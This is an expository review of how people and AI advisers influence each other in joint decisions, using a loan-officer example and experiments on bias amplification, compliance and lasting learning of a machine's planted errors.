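# Human-machine association effects in joint decision-making: telling what a machine learned from a person and what a person learned from a machine

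## Why agreement does not show who learned from whom

A joint decision is one that a person and a machine both contribute to. Usually the machine recommends and the person chooses. For example, a judge reads a risk score before setting bail, or a bank employee reads a credit score before granting a loan. Over months, each can change the other. The person may adopt the machine's tendencies, and developers may train the machine's next version on the person's decisions. An association effect is a lasting change in the person or the machine caused by their working together.

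Kumar, Chen and Wang (2025) note in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* that researchers use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, and that "co" sometimes means "collaborative" and sometimes "mutual". Evidence on change in both directions is also limited. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, and found that only seven dealt with mutual adaptation and only 11 observed people and machines beyond a single episode.

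### The cycle of a joint decision

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) divides joint decision-making into four steps. A case arrives, the machine suggests an action that may be wrong, the person decides, and the person sees a result that depends on the decision. Over many rounds, the person learns from these results when to trust the machine.

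In practice the fourth step is often missing. A bank that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that applicant would have repaid. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

As a fifth step, the record of the case may become training data. A machine learns from examples that are each labeled with an answer. The label may be the ground truth, meaning the correct answer, but where nobody knows that, the label is often what a person decided. Retraining, which means building a new version of the machine from newer data, then creates a feedback loop in which the machine's output changes human decisions and those decisions train the machine. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes such loops in the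 recommender systems of online platforms. A loop can amplify a small bias or settle at a point where further retraining changes little.

### One rise in agreement, five explanations

In an invented example, a loan officer and a machine judge the same 100 loan files in January and again in June, answering "approve" or "refuse" for each. In January the officer records each answer before seeing the machine's, and the two agree on 70 files. They work together on other applications through the spring, and the bank retrains the machine. In June the officer judges the 100 files with the retrained machine's recommendations on the screen, and the two agree on 90.

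The machine may have learned from the officer. The spring decisions served as labels, and on 20 of the 30 disputed files the new version gives the officer's January answer.

Perhaps the officer learned from the machine and now judges those 20 files as the machine always did, even when the screen is off.

The officer and the machine may also have learned from a common source. Repayments that came in during the spring could have shown that the officer had been wrong about one type of applicant and the machine about another. The officer and the machine would then each have changed their decisions on ten files without learning anything from each other.

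Perhaps nobody learned anything, either. The officer may still give the same 100 answers as in January when working alone, but follow the recommendation on 20 files when it is shown. This is compliance, which means following advice on the current case without necessarily judging the next one differently. Psychologists call it automation bias when the officer follows a recommendation despite evidence against it in the file.

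The fifth explanation combines these. Suppose the January machine refused 20 seasonal workers whom the officer would have approved. During the spring the officer complied with similar refusals, and the bank then built the June version entirely from the officer's spring decisions. The rule of refusing seasonal workers came from the January machine and reached the June version through the officer's decisions, but anyone who inspects the training data will conclude that the machine learned it from a person.

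The agreement count goes from 70 to 90 in all five stories. The count also does not reflect changes on files where the two already agreed, because it would stay the same if both reversed their answers.

All of these explanations are plausible. *Do We Learn From Each Other* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports three online experiments on classifying emotions in which people and machines learned from each other, though the learning did not arise spontaneously and depended on how the work was arranged. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) supports the common-source explanation. It reports a reanalysis of three studies in which participants came to align with a better-performing AI over successive trials, but only when informative signals were available. It also cites a survey of 124 studies of human-AI decisions, six of which told participants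 how their decisions had turned out. Most laboratory studies therefore exclude the common source by not telling participants the outcomes, but a bank cannot keep outcomes out of its decisions in this way.

### Asking the same files again

The bank can rule out some of the five stories if it has kept a copy of the January machine. It runs the saved machine and the June machine on the 100 files and counts the answers that differ. It also gives the officer a withdrawal test, in which the officer judges the files with the recommendations hidden, and compares the answers with those from January. These two comparisons distinguish the five stories, in their simplest forms, as follows.

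| What happened | Machine's answers that changed | Officer's unaided answers that changed | June agreement with advice hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learned from officer | 20 | 0 | 90 |
| Officer learned from machine | 0 | 20 | 90 |
| Both learned from repayments | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Officer complied | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Old advice returned through the officer | 0 | 0 | 70 |

Comparing the two machines shows whether the machine changed and on which files, and comparing the officer's two sets of unaided answers shows the same for the officer. The last column shows how much of the agreement was compliance. If agreement falls back to 70 when the recommendations are removed, agreement on the extra 20 files depended on the officer seeing them.

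Suppose the officer's unaided answers have not changed, and they match the June machine's on 90 files. Disagreements have then fallen from 30 to 10, so the machine's answers must have changed on at least 20 files. They could have changed on as many as 40, if the machine switched to the officer's answer on all 30 disputed files and away from it on ten others. This reasoning requires the officer's unaided answers, because if the 90 matches were counted from decisions the officer made with the advice in view, the machine need not have changed at all.

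The last two rows of the table are identical, and further tests of the officer or the machines will not distinguish them. The bank needs to know which recommendations the officer had seen when making the decisions that later became labels. Pedreschi and colleagues ask for records, at every turn of the loop, of what the machine recommended, how people reacted, and how the retraining used those reactions. They add that existing studies typically have only the people's choices. A bank can store a machine and run it again years later, but it cannot return the officer to how they were in January, so it cannot later recover unaided judgements that it did not record at the time.

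### Compliance without learning, and learning without a change of judgement

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, formalize the distinction between compliance and learning for a judge who receives a machine's recommendations. Each judge has a default decision function, λ, which turns the facts of a case into a decision without any advice. When the machine recommends a different decision, the judge follows it with some probability J, which represents compliance. In these terms, a judge who has learned from the machine about the cases themselves is one whose λ has changed.

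A person can follow a machine's good advice, even when it comes with reasons, and retain almost none of it. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports an experiment that shows this. Participants chose which of two meals contained more of some nutrient. They were tested on each nutritional fact before getting help, while they had help, and afterwards without it. The researchers scored improvement over the pre-test roughly as a share of the improvement still possible. When a simulated assistant gave a recommendation with an explanation, participants improved by 0.34 while they had the help, against 0.17 in a baseline condition that told them only whether they had been right. On the later question the scores were 0.21 and 0.19, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking people to commit to an answer before they saw the recommendation did not help them learn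 either. Participants did learn when the assistant gave only the explanation and left the choice to them, scoring 0.34 on the later question against 0.14 in the baseline. The assistant was always right and the whole session took about six minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence about habits that form over months with a fallible machine.

The opposite case is easier to overlook. Bansal and colleagues had online workers sort objects with the help of an AI that was at first right 80% of the time. The correct labels were random, so workers could not get better at the task itself and could learn only where the AI tended to err. Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers replaced the AI with a version that was right 85% of the time. Teams whose new AI made new kinds of errors did worse than they had with the old one, because workers had to relearn when to trust it. The workers had learned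 J, and when to raise or lower it, from working with the machine, but a withdrawal test of their judgement of the objects would have shown no change.

### What random assignment adds

Putting the same files to the officer and the machine again shows which of them changed their answers, but not why. If the June machine now agrees with the officer on 20 files where it used to disagree, it may have learned from the officer's decisions. But if the officer was right about those files, repayments alone would have moved the machine's answers in the same direction. Likewise, an officer who has moved towards a machine that was right may have learned from the machine or from the repayments.

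The same problem arises in studies of social networks. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) proves that observation alone cannot in general separate influence from a hidden prior similarity, unless researchers make strong assumptions or measure the hidden traits. In the paper's example, Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him, the two may have become friends because they both love thrills, or the bridge may be falling down with both of them on it.

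A before-and-after comparison of one person has a related weakness. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) argue that people also change through practice and the passage of time, so a person should be compared with how they would be after a different history, not with a fixed starting point. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) mentions a study in which people's unaided accuracy on new claims fell over four weeks of dialogues with an AI. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the dialogues caused the fall.

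A bank can estimate how its loan officers' judgments would have changed without a machine's advice by choosing at random who sees it. Suppose 100 of its 200 officers see the advice during the spring, while all 200 receive the same repayment reports. In June, all of them judge a set of test files unaided. If the advised officers have moved towards the machine's judgments on 20 files on average and the others on 14, the advice accounts for about six files. Repayments, practice and everything else common to both groups account for the other 14. The machine is easier to test because the bank can train one copy on the officers' decisions and another on repayments for the same loans. Any systematic difference between the copies comes from the training labels.

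In a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues randomly chose the bail hearings at which a judge would see a risk-assessment formula's recommendation. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when it was hidden and about 75.5% when it was shown. The formula was the same in both groups, so the difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) is an effect of showing the advice. Agreement was already high when the judge had not seen the recommendation for that case, so a high rate of agreement does not by itself show influence.

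Raji and Liu, who examined an earlier analysis of this trial, point out that it involved a single judge and assumed that nothing carried over from one case to the next. A judge who sees scores in only half the cases may ignore them to stay consistent, or may pick up patterns from them and apply these to the other half. If the judge does apply them, the 70% already includes some of the machine's influence. Randomising cases is therefore suitable for studying compliance, but studying learning requires randomising people and following them over time. According to *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), a review of trials, 69% randomised decision-makers, but only 18.6% examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or lasted after the assistance ended.

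Intervening resolves only some ambiguities. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates. A user who overlooks half of all successes, choosing between options that succeed 80% and 40% of the time, behaves exactly like a user who notices every success and whose options succeed 40% and 20% of the time, so no number of observed choices can distinguish them. Forcing a run of failures exposes a user with confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against a favoured option and stays with it, but it reveals nothing about a user who only overlooks successes, because that user registers failures correctly.

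### Why the origin matters

The first reason to find out who learned from whom is that the right repair depends on it. Restraining Joey also protects Ian if Ian would jump off the bridge because Joey did, but not if both would jump because the bridge is collapsing. Similarly, a bank that finds its machine refusing seasonal workers without cause can correct the software, but if the rule came from the officer's decisions, the next retraining will bring it back. If the rule came from the machine and the officer has since adopted it, the officer will keep applying it even after the machine is switched off. Blame also depends on where the rule came from, since decisions signed by the officer in the training data may follow a rule that began in the software.

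The other reason is that a human check catches fewer of the machine's errors when it is not independent. Suppose the machine misses 10% of bad loans and the officer, judging separately, also misses 10%. If their errors are unrelated, only 1% of bad loans get past both. If the officer has come to judge as the machine does, 10% get past both, even though both still review every file. Rules that require human oversight of machines depend on the lower figure. A bank would see agreement rise from 70 files to 90 as the officer came to judge like the machine, but it could see the same rise if both had become better at judging loans.

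## An experiment on judging faces

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, traced a small bias from one group of people into a machine, and from the machine into another group. In the experiments on faces and on moving dots, participants answered each case before they saw the machine's answer, so the researchers could tell learning from compliance.

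### From people to a network and on to other people

Participants saw an array of 12 faces for half a second and answered whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The researchers took the faces from an existing set of 50, which changed in small steps from a sad to a happy expression of the same person, so they knew the correct answer for every array. Exactly half of the arrays were sad on average.

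Fifty people judged 100 arrays each and answered "sad" for 53.08% of them, a bias of about three percentage points. Much of this bias came from inexperience with the task. They answered "sad" 56.7% of the time in the first quarter of the trials and 51.9% in the rest.

The researchers then trained a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier, on these 5,000 answers. Given 300 new arrays, half of them sad, the network classified about 65% as sad. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on the correct answers instead, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias. The bias therefore came from the people's answers, but the network made it about five times as large.

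Another 50 people first judged 150 arrays alone and answered "sad" for 49.9% of them. They then judged 300 more with the network. For each array, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer for two seconds, and could then change their answer. They changed it in 32.7% of cases where the network's answer differed from theirs and in 0.3% of cases where it matched.

Those changes are compliance, so to measure learning the researchers looked at the answers people gave before seeing the network's output for the same array. "Sad" made up 56.3% of these first answers over the whole session with the network, up from 49.9% at baseline. The share rose from 50.7% in the first block of 50 arrays to 61.4% in the last.

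An experiment can record judgements before and after advice without testing learning. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) also used this order. They asked 377 people how likely it was that a person in a photograph was over 21, then asked again after an AI recommendation. People moved towards the recommendation by seven percentage points on average. This measures how far one recommendation moves one judgement. The faces experiment compares first answers from early and late in the session, so it measures the effect of all the earlier advice.

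### Why the network amplified the bias

Glickman and Sharot suspected that the network had amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. They tested this by training the network on four sets of labels. In the table, "bias" means the percentage of "sad" answers minus 50.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Network's accuracy | Network's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
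| Ground truth | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| Ground truth, with 3% of labels switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random labels, 53% of them "sad" | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

The mechanism is clearest when the labels are random. Training adjusts a network to match as many labels as possible, but here the faces don't help predict the label. A network that answers "sad" for a random 53% of arrays will match 0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 of the labels, or 50.2%. Always answering "sad" matches 53%, so it is the best strategy available, and the network learned it.

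Minimising errors does no such harm when the labels are nearly clean. Switching 3% of all labels affects only three of every 50 happy arrays. The other 47 are still labelled "happy", so "happy" remains the best answer to an array that looks happy.

People's answers fall between these extremes. In an invented example, people judge 1,000 arrays. They answer "sad" for 70% of the 350 that are clearly sad, 60% of the 300 that are ambiguous, and 30% of the 350 that are clearly happy, for a total of 245 + 180 + 105 = 530 "sad" answers, or 53%. A classifier that can only tell these three types apart is most accurate when it gives each type its most common label. It then answers "sad" for all 350 clearly sad arrays and all 300 ambiguous ones, or 65% of the total, so people's 60% tendency to answer "sad" on ambiguous arrays becomes 100%. The real network also made mistakes on clearer arrays, so its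 65% did not arise in exactly this way.

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, had already worked out the general case for two classes whose evidence follows overlapping bell curves. The bias of the most accurate possible classifier depends on how common each label is and how far apart the two curves are. If 53% of the labels are "sad" and the centres of the curves are two standard deviations apart, their formula gives "sad" for 53.5% of cases. This rises to 55% at a distance of one standard deviation, 66% at 0.3 and 89% at 0.1. The classifier relies more on the majority label as the evidence becomes less informative. Correcting this bias in any way makes the classifier less accurate at predicting the labels. When both labels are equally common, the formula gives no bias.

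Leino and colleagues also found an avoidable form of amplification, in which a network with too little training data gives too much weight to weak clues that mostly favor the same answer. This may have added to the bias in the faces experiment. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) found in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* that the amount of amplification was correlated with a model's accuracy, capacity and overconfidence and with the amount of training data. However, Glickman and Sharot got similar results from networks with other designs.

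The table also shows why a developer could miss the problem. The network classified 66% of arrays correctly, while the people who supplied its labels had classified 63% correctly. A developer who compared only these figures would have concluded that the network was slightly better than the people.

### The machine's answers and the belief that they came from a machine

The researchers tested whether people would amplify the bias as the network had. Fifty participants saw 100 arrays, each with an answer from someone in the original group, and then judged ten new arrays alone. They answered "sad" for 54.8%, which is not reliably different from the original group's 53%. They had seen far fewer answers than the network, but a supplementary experiment that gave people and the network identical training sets produced the same contrast.

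Another 50 people then judged arrays alongside these human answers. The share of "sad" in their first answers barely changed, from 50.6% at baseline to 51.5%. Practice and tiredness are therefore unlikely to explain why the people who worked with the network drifted towards "sad", since both groups judged the same number of arrays.

However, the human answers were less biased than the network's, and participants knew that they came from people. To separate the effects of these differences, Glickman and Sharot misinformed two more groups of 50. One group worked with the network but believed its answers came from another participant. The other saw human answers but believed they came from an AI.

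| Real source of the answers | What participants were told | First answers changed after a disagreement | Rise in "sad" first answers over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Another person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (could be chance) |

Compliance depended mostly on whether participants believed they were dealing with an AI or a person. They changed about 32% of disputed answers when they believed it was an AI, regardless of who had actually produced the advice, and 11% to 17% when they believed it was a person.

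Learning depended more on the answers themselves than on where participants thought they came from. Averaged over what participants were told, the network's answers raised the share of "sad" first answers by about 3.5 points more than human answers did. Averaged over the real source, believing that the answers came from an AI added about two points. In the researchers' statistical analysis, the real source affected first answers overall, while the belief detectably affected only how fast the bias grew from block to block. A bank that told its loan officers less about where a recommendation came from might therefore reduce compliance considerably but learning less.

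Participants may have learned more from the network than from other people because the network's answers were more consistent as well as more biased. The human answers came from 50 people, six from each, and people disagree with one another. The researchers recruited each group separately, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gaps in the table.

None of the groups became more biased than its source. People who knew they were working with the network ended up answering "sad" 61.4% of the time, compared with 65% for the network. People who saw human answers but thought they came from an AI ended up at 54.6%, compared with 54.8% for the people who gave those answers. The network amplified the bias, and people then moved towards the network's answers.

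### Moving dots and misjudged influence

In the faces task the bias started with people, but Glickman and Sharot also wanted to know what happens when it starts with the machine. They showed 120 people a screen of 100 moving dots for one second and asked what percentage had moved from left to right. The true figure averaged 50%, and participants working alone showed no reliable bias.

Each participant then did 30 trials with each of three algorithms. The accurate algorithm always gave the right percentage. The biased one overestimated it by 25 points on average. The noisy one was wrong by about as much, but in either direction at random. Participants gave their own estimate and decided how much weight the algorithm should have in the joint answer before they saw its figure, so they had to base the weight on their general opinion of the algorithm.

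When people worked with the biased algorithm, their own estimates were too high by 2.7 points on average, compared with 0.6 when they had worked alone. The accurate and noisy algorithms produced no reliable shift. Because the biased and noisy algorithms made errors of the same size, the shift must have come from the biased algorithm's errors always going in the same direction. The shift was small compared with the algorithm's own bias of 25 points, but it grew with exposure. Another 50 people, who worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks, acquired a bias of about five points, which increased by roughly a point per block.

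The accurate algorithm improved people's estimates, reducing their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In a longer follow-up with another 50 people, the improvement was about 3.6 points. Participants gave these estimates before seeing the algorithm's figure for the trial, so they were not simply copying it. An association effect can therefore improve a person's judgment, and learning from an accurate machine is much the same experience as learning from a biased one.

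Participants were poor judges of how much each algorithm had influenced them. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the accurate algorithm's influence about a point higher than the biased one's, but Glickman and Sharot calculate that the two had been equally influential. That conclusion is weaker than it looks because it compares two different quantities, a shift in one direction and a reduction in error. The researchers put these on a common scale in two ways and found no significant difference with either method, but one of the estimates was very imprecise. Participants may also have understood "influence" to mean the weight they had knowingly given an algorithm.

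Comparing the biased and noisy algorithms avoids the problem of scale. Participants' ratings of the two did not differ reliably, although only the biased algorithm had shifted their estimates to the right. This is reason enough not to rely on a loan officer's own account of whether a machine has changed how they judge loans.

### Images of financial managers

In the third experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used commercial image generator, for photographs of a financial manager. Of the 100 images they used, 85 showed White men. They then recruited 100 people and asked each of them 100 times which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The six were always a man and a woman from each of three groups: White, Asian and Black.

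Half of the participants, chosen at random, next looked at the generated images of managers, three at a time for a second and a half. The other half, the control group, looked at abstract fractal patterns. Everyone then answered the original question another 100 times. The group that saw the managers chose White men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%, while the control group's share fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. These changes differ by about seven percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from one to 13, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

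Random assignment makes it likely that the images caused the shift, but the experiment does not show that their source mattered. The control group saw no faces at all, and ordinary photographs with the same imbalance might have had the same effect. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) tested this directly in a preregistered experiment, reported in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*. Generated faces that under-represented some groups increased people's racial and gender biases, and more inclusive sets of faces reduced them. Telling people that the images came from an AI made no detectable difference. The content of images therefore seems to matter more than what people believe about their source, as it did for learning in the faces task.

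The question about financial managers also lacks the kind of ground truth that the faces and dots have. Glickman and Sharot argue that White men are not the natural answer, since men hold only 44% of such jobs in the United States. The experiment measures a shift towards the machine's output, and whether that shift is an increase in error depends on how one reads the employment statistics.

A larger study, *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, found no such increase. Sim, Brigham and colleagues ran three experiments in 2025 with 1,881 people in total. Some participants saw Stable Diffusion's images of 12 occupations in which all or most of the people fitted the gender stereotype, while others saw only images of objects. A reaction-time test then measured how strongly they associated men with brilliance. The stereotyped images did not strengthen this association, although images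 that reversed the stereotype weakened it. The researchers suggest that the association was already strong and the exposure too brief to add to it. The measures also differed, since Glickman and Sharot asked about the same occupation people had just seen, whereas Sim and colleagues tested a much broader association. Images may change what people expect a financial manager to look like without changing their general beliefs about men and women.

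### Whether the experiments show a loop

In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, one group of people supplied labels that influenced a network, and the network then influenced a second group. Glickman and Sharot call the result a feedback loop, but they did not close the loop by training a new network on the second group's answers. The people who supplied the labels never worked with the network, so no participant had their own bias fed back to them.

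The people who worked with the network answered "sad" slightly too often in their first 30 arrays, at 52.2%, but this tendency had disappeared before they saw the network's answers, so they had almost no bias left for it to amplify. The people who supplied the labels also became less biased as they went on. The excess of "sad" answers in the first quarter of their trials accounts for more than half of the bias in the whole set of 5,000. Training gave early and late answers equal weight, so the network learned a bias that the labelers were already losing, and the people who later worked with it picked up that bias again.

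Another round might have made the bias larger, since the second group's answers were less balanced than the first group's. In the table of label sets, the network amplified a three-point bias only when the labels were unreliable, so a developer who can obtain correct labels for ambiguous cases would prevent most of this amplification. Any further increase also depends on whether people keep the bias once the machine is gone, which Glickman and Sharot leave as an open question.

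The tasks were artificial in ways that probably favoured learning from the machine. Participants had half a second to look at 12 faces and were often wrong, and after each answer they saw the network's answer rather than the correct one. Under those conditions it is reasonable to learn from an apparently competent partner. A loan officer has more time and evidence, and eventually finds out whether some loans are repaid. But confidence may protect people less than expected. In Kovach and colleagues' age-guessing task, people changed their answers most when the AI contradicted a judgement they had been almost certain of, although such judgements also have the most room to change.

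The other two experiments cover only the step from machine to person. The researchers wrote the dot algorithms' errors in by hand, without using human data. Stable Diffusion did learn from images that people had put online, but it does not simply exaggerate the imbalances in them. AlDahoul and colleagues examined 88,714 images from the training data of a later version and found that men and women appeared equally often, yet 65% of the images that version generated for "a photo of a person" showed men. White people made up 63% of the training images but only 47% of the generated ones, so the generator reduced the racial imbalance.

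Later work supports parts of the chain. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), people chose character traits for strangers in photographs, first alone and then with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. Stereotyped recommendations made people's choices more stereotyped than at baseline, and the researchers repeated the result with 191 new participants. But the recommendations were on the screen when people chose, so the experiment cannot show whether people learned the bias or only complied with the recommendations.

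Groups that mix people and machines do not always drift in one direction. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which networks of AI systems lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed networks of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better. It also cites preliminary evidence from Gaubert and colleagues that opinions in mixed networks ended up less polarised. Participants in the faces experiment all worked with the same network, whose bias stayed constant, and they had no contact with other people who might have disagreed with it.

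## A simulated diagnosis task with the machine taken away

The faces experiment did not establish whether people keep a machine's bias once the machine is gone. A year earlier, Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had tested this by having people classify images with an assistant that was always wrong about one kind of image, and then without it. The researchers knew of no earlier experiment that had looked for a machine's bias in people's later unaided decisions.

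### An assistant with a planted error

Participants checked tissue samples for a fictitious disease. Each sample was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that a majority of dark cells meant disease, and the other half that a majority of light cells did. The mix ranged from 80% dark and 20% light (80/20) to 20/80. Everyone first had to classify at least five of six practice samples correctly.

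The researchers wrote the assistant's recommendations instead of using a real AI. They displayed each one, "positive" or "negative", above the sample. The recommendations were wrong for every 40/60 sample and right for all the others, so the assistant was about 83% accurate in the first two experiments and 75% accurate in the third.

Experiment 1, with 169 psychology students, had no unaided phase and so measured only compliance. In Experiment 2, 199 online participants classified 60 samples, and half of the participants had the assistant's help. Everyone then classified 25 more samples alone. In Experiment 3, 197 online participants classified 40 samples with the assistant and 40 without, and the researchers varied the order to see whether working alone first would protect people. The table gives the share of 40/60 samples that each group misclassified.

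| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assisted | 19% | none |
| 1: alone | 6% | none |
| 2: assisted, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 3: assisted, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 3: alone, then assisted | 7% | 37% |

In Experiment 2, the assistant raised errors by 29 percentage points while it was on and by 13 points after it was removed, so a little under half of the effect remained. In Experiment 3, nearly all of the effect remained. People who first worked alone made as many errors once they got the assistant as people who had it from the start. Noticing the assistant's mistakes did not reliably prevent errors either. In Experiment 3, 81% of participants said they had detected mistakes in the recommendations.

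The bias also spread to samples on which the assistant had never given advice. These samples, included in the unaided phases, had equal numbers of dark and light cells and so had no correct answer. In Experiment 2, people who had used the assistant classified an average of 2.9 of the five samples in the direction of its error, compared with 2.2 for people who had always worked alone. In Experiment 3, the averages were 3.7 and 2.7.

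### Why a planted error identifies its source

When the assisted group in Experiment 2 worked alone, it misclassified 18% of the 40/60 samples and only 2% of the 60/40 samples. Tiredness, boredom or lack of practice could lower accuracy after a machine is removed, but they should affect both kinds of sample about equally, because one is the mirror image of the other. The difference suggests that the group learned a specific error from the machine. An unusual mistake shared by a person and a machine is stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct answer.

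The case that people learned the error from the assistant is stronger if their errors change when researchers change the assistant's. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, planted the error in the 40/60 samples in one experiment and in the 60/40 samples in two others. In the last of these, people who had used the assistant without a warning later misclassified 24% of the 60/40 samples and 6% of the 40/60 samples when working alone. People who had never used it misclassified 6% and 13%, respectively. If anything, people without the assistant tended to misjudge the 40/60 samples, so the high error rate on the 60/40 samples must have come from the assistant.

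A shared error that nobody planted is much weaker evidence that people learned it from the machine. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds that the errors of human forecasters and language models were already strongly correlated (0.87) before the release of ChatGPT. The paper attributes this to human biases that the models inherited from their training data. Similarly, if a bank's loan officers and machine both refuse seasonal workers, the bank can't tell from this alone whether the officers learned to do so from the machine. It could plant an error to find out whether officers learn from the machine, but only in a training exercise, since a planted error in real decisions would harm applicants.

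### What people may have learned

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors that remained. People may have stopped examining the samples closely and needed time to start again, or they may have learned a new way of classifying them. The researchers lean towards the second explanation, because errors in Experiment 3 did not fade during the unaided phase and because the bias spread to the ambiguous samples.

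If people did learn something, they may have shifted their threshold for calling a sample mostly dark, so that 40% dark cells was now enough, rather than learned a special rule for 40/60 samples. A shifted threshold would also tilt judgements of 50/50 samples towards dark, cause a few errors on 30/70 samples and prevent some on 60/40 samples. The results of Experiment 3 fit this pattern. People working alone after using the assistant misclassified 5% of the 30/70 samples, although the assistant had always been right about those, while people who had not yet used it misclassified almost none. On 60/40 samples, people who had used the assistant misclassified 1%, and those who had not misclassified 4%. These differences are small and the researchers did not test them, but they suggest that people who pick up a machine's bias can go on to make errors the machine never made.

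### Warning people about errors

The 2026 experiments tested whether a warning would stop people from acquiring the bias. They used the same two phases, with 60 assisted samples followed by 25 unaided ones. Before the first phase of Experiment 1, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest received no figure. In Experiments 2 and 3, with 198 and 243 online participants, the warning said only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Experiment 3 added a group that read the warning but never used the assistant.

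The table shows the share of samples with the planted error that people misclassified. The figures for Experiment 2 are averages of two equal-sized subgroups.

| Experiment | What participants read | With the assistant | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
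| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, never assisted | 4% | 6% |

In Experiment 1, students who read "20% wrong" followed the bad advice less than students who were given no figure, and this difference was reliable in the second half of the assisted phase. The difference in the unaided phase could have been due to chance. In Experiment 2, people who were warned made fewer errors overall than people who were not, and the gap did not change detectably when the assistant was switched off.

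Experiment 3 is harder to interpret. The warning barely affected compliance. In the unaided phase, unwarned people made reliably more errors than people who had never had the assistant, while warned people did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the acquired bias. However, testing the warning's effect requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups directly, and these did not differ reliably.

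Together, the experiments suggest that warnings reduced both compliance and lasting learning. A rough pooling of the published averages, using the "20% wrong" group from Experiment 1, gives a reduction of about 11 percentage points while the assistant was on (95% confidence interval 5 to 17) and about 12 points after it was removed (6 to 17). People who reject bad advice may have less opportunity to learn from it, although Experiment 3 does not fit this explanation well. No experiment found that a warning reduced the spread of the bias to 50/50 samples.

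The warnings probably did not work by giving people a more accurate idea of how often the assistant was wrong. In Experiment 1, the students who received no figure followed the bad advice most often, but their estimate of the assistant's error rate was the most accurate, at 22% compared with the true 17%. The "20% wrong" group guessed 27% and the "80% correct" group 35%.

### Whether people keep good habits

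Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, looked for lasting benefits as well as lasting bias. They gave the tissue task, with the same planted error, to 86 medical students, half of whom had the assistant in the first phase. The assisted students misclassified 35% of the 40/60 samples with the assistant and 26% once it was removed, while the control group misclassified 1% in both phases. On the other samples, where the assistant had always been right, the assisted students made almost no errors without it, while the control group made errors on 2%. The researchers describe this as a modest improvement in skill.

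The improvement and the bias may both come from a shift in the students' threshold. Such a shift would produce more errors on 40/60 samples and fewer on 60/40 samples without making students any better at telling dark from light. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues raise this possibility about a related diagnosis study, in which higher unaided accuracy could reflect either better discrimination or a shifted threshold. The task was also so easy that there was little room to improve. The moving-dots experiment with the accurate algorithm is better evidence that people can learn something useful from a machine, although nobody tested what remained after the algorithm was removed.

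A machine can also prevent people from learning what they would have learned without it. *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 291 people chose between a risky and a safe investment after seeing the opinions of four experts. The experts' reliability followed a hidden pattern, which participants could work out from the result of each decision. For the first 30 decisions, about half of the participants also saw the prediction of a model that was right roughly 85% of the time. The researchers then removed the model without warning, and everyone made 30 more decisions.

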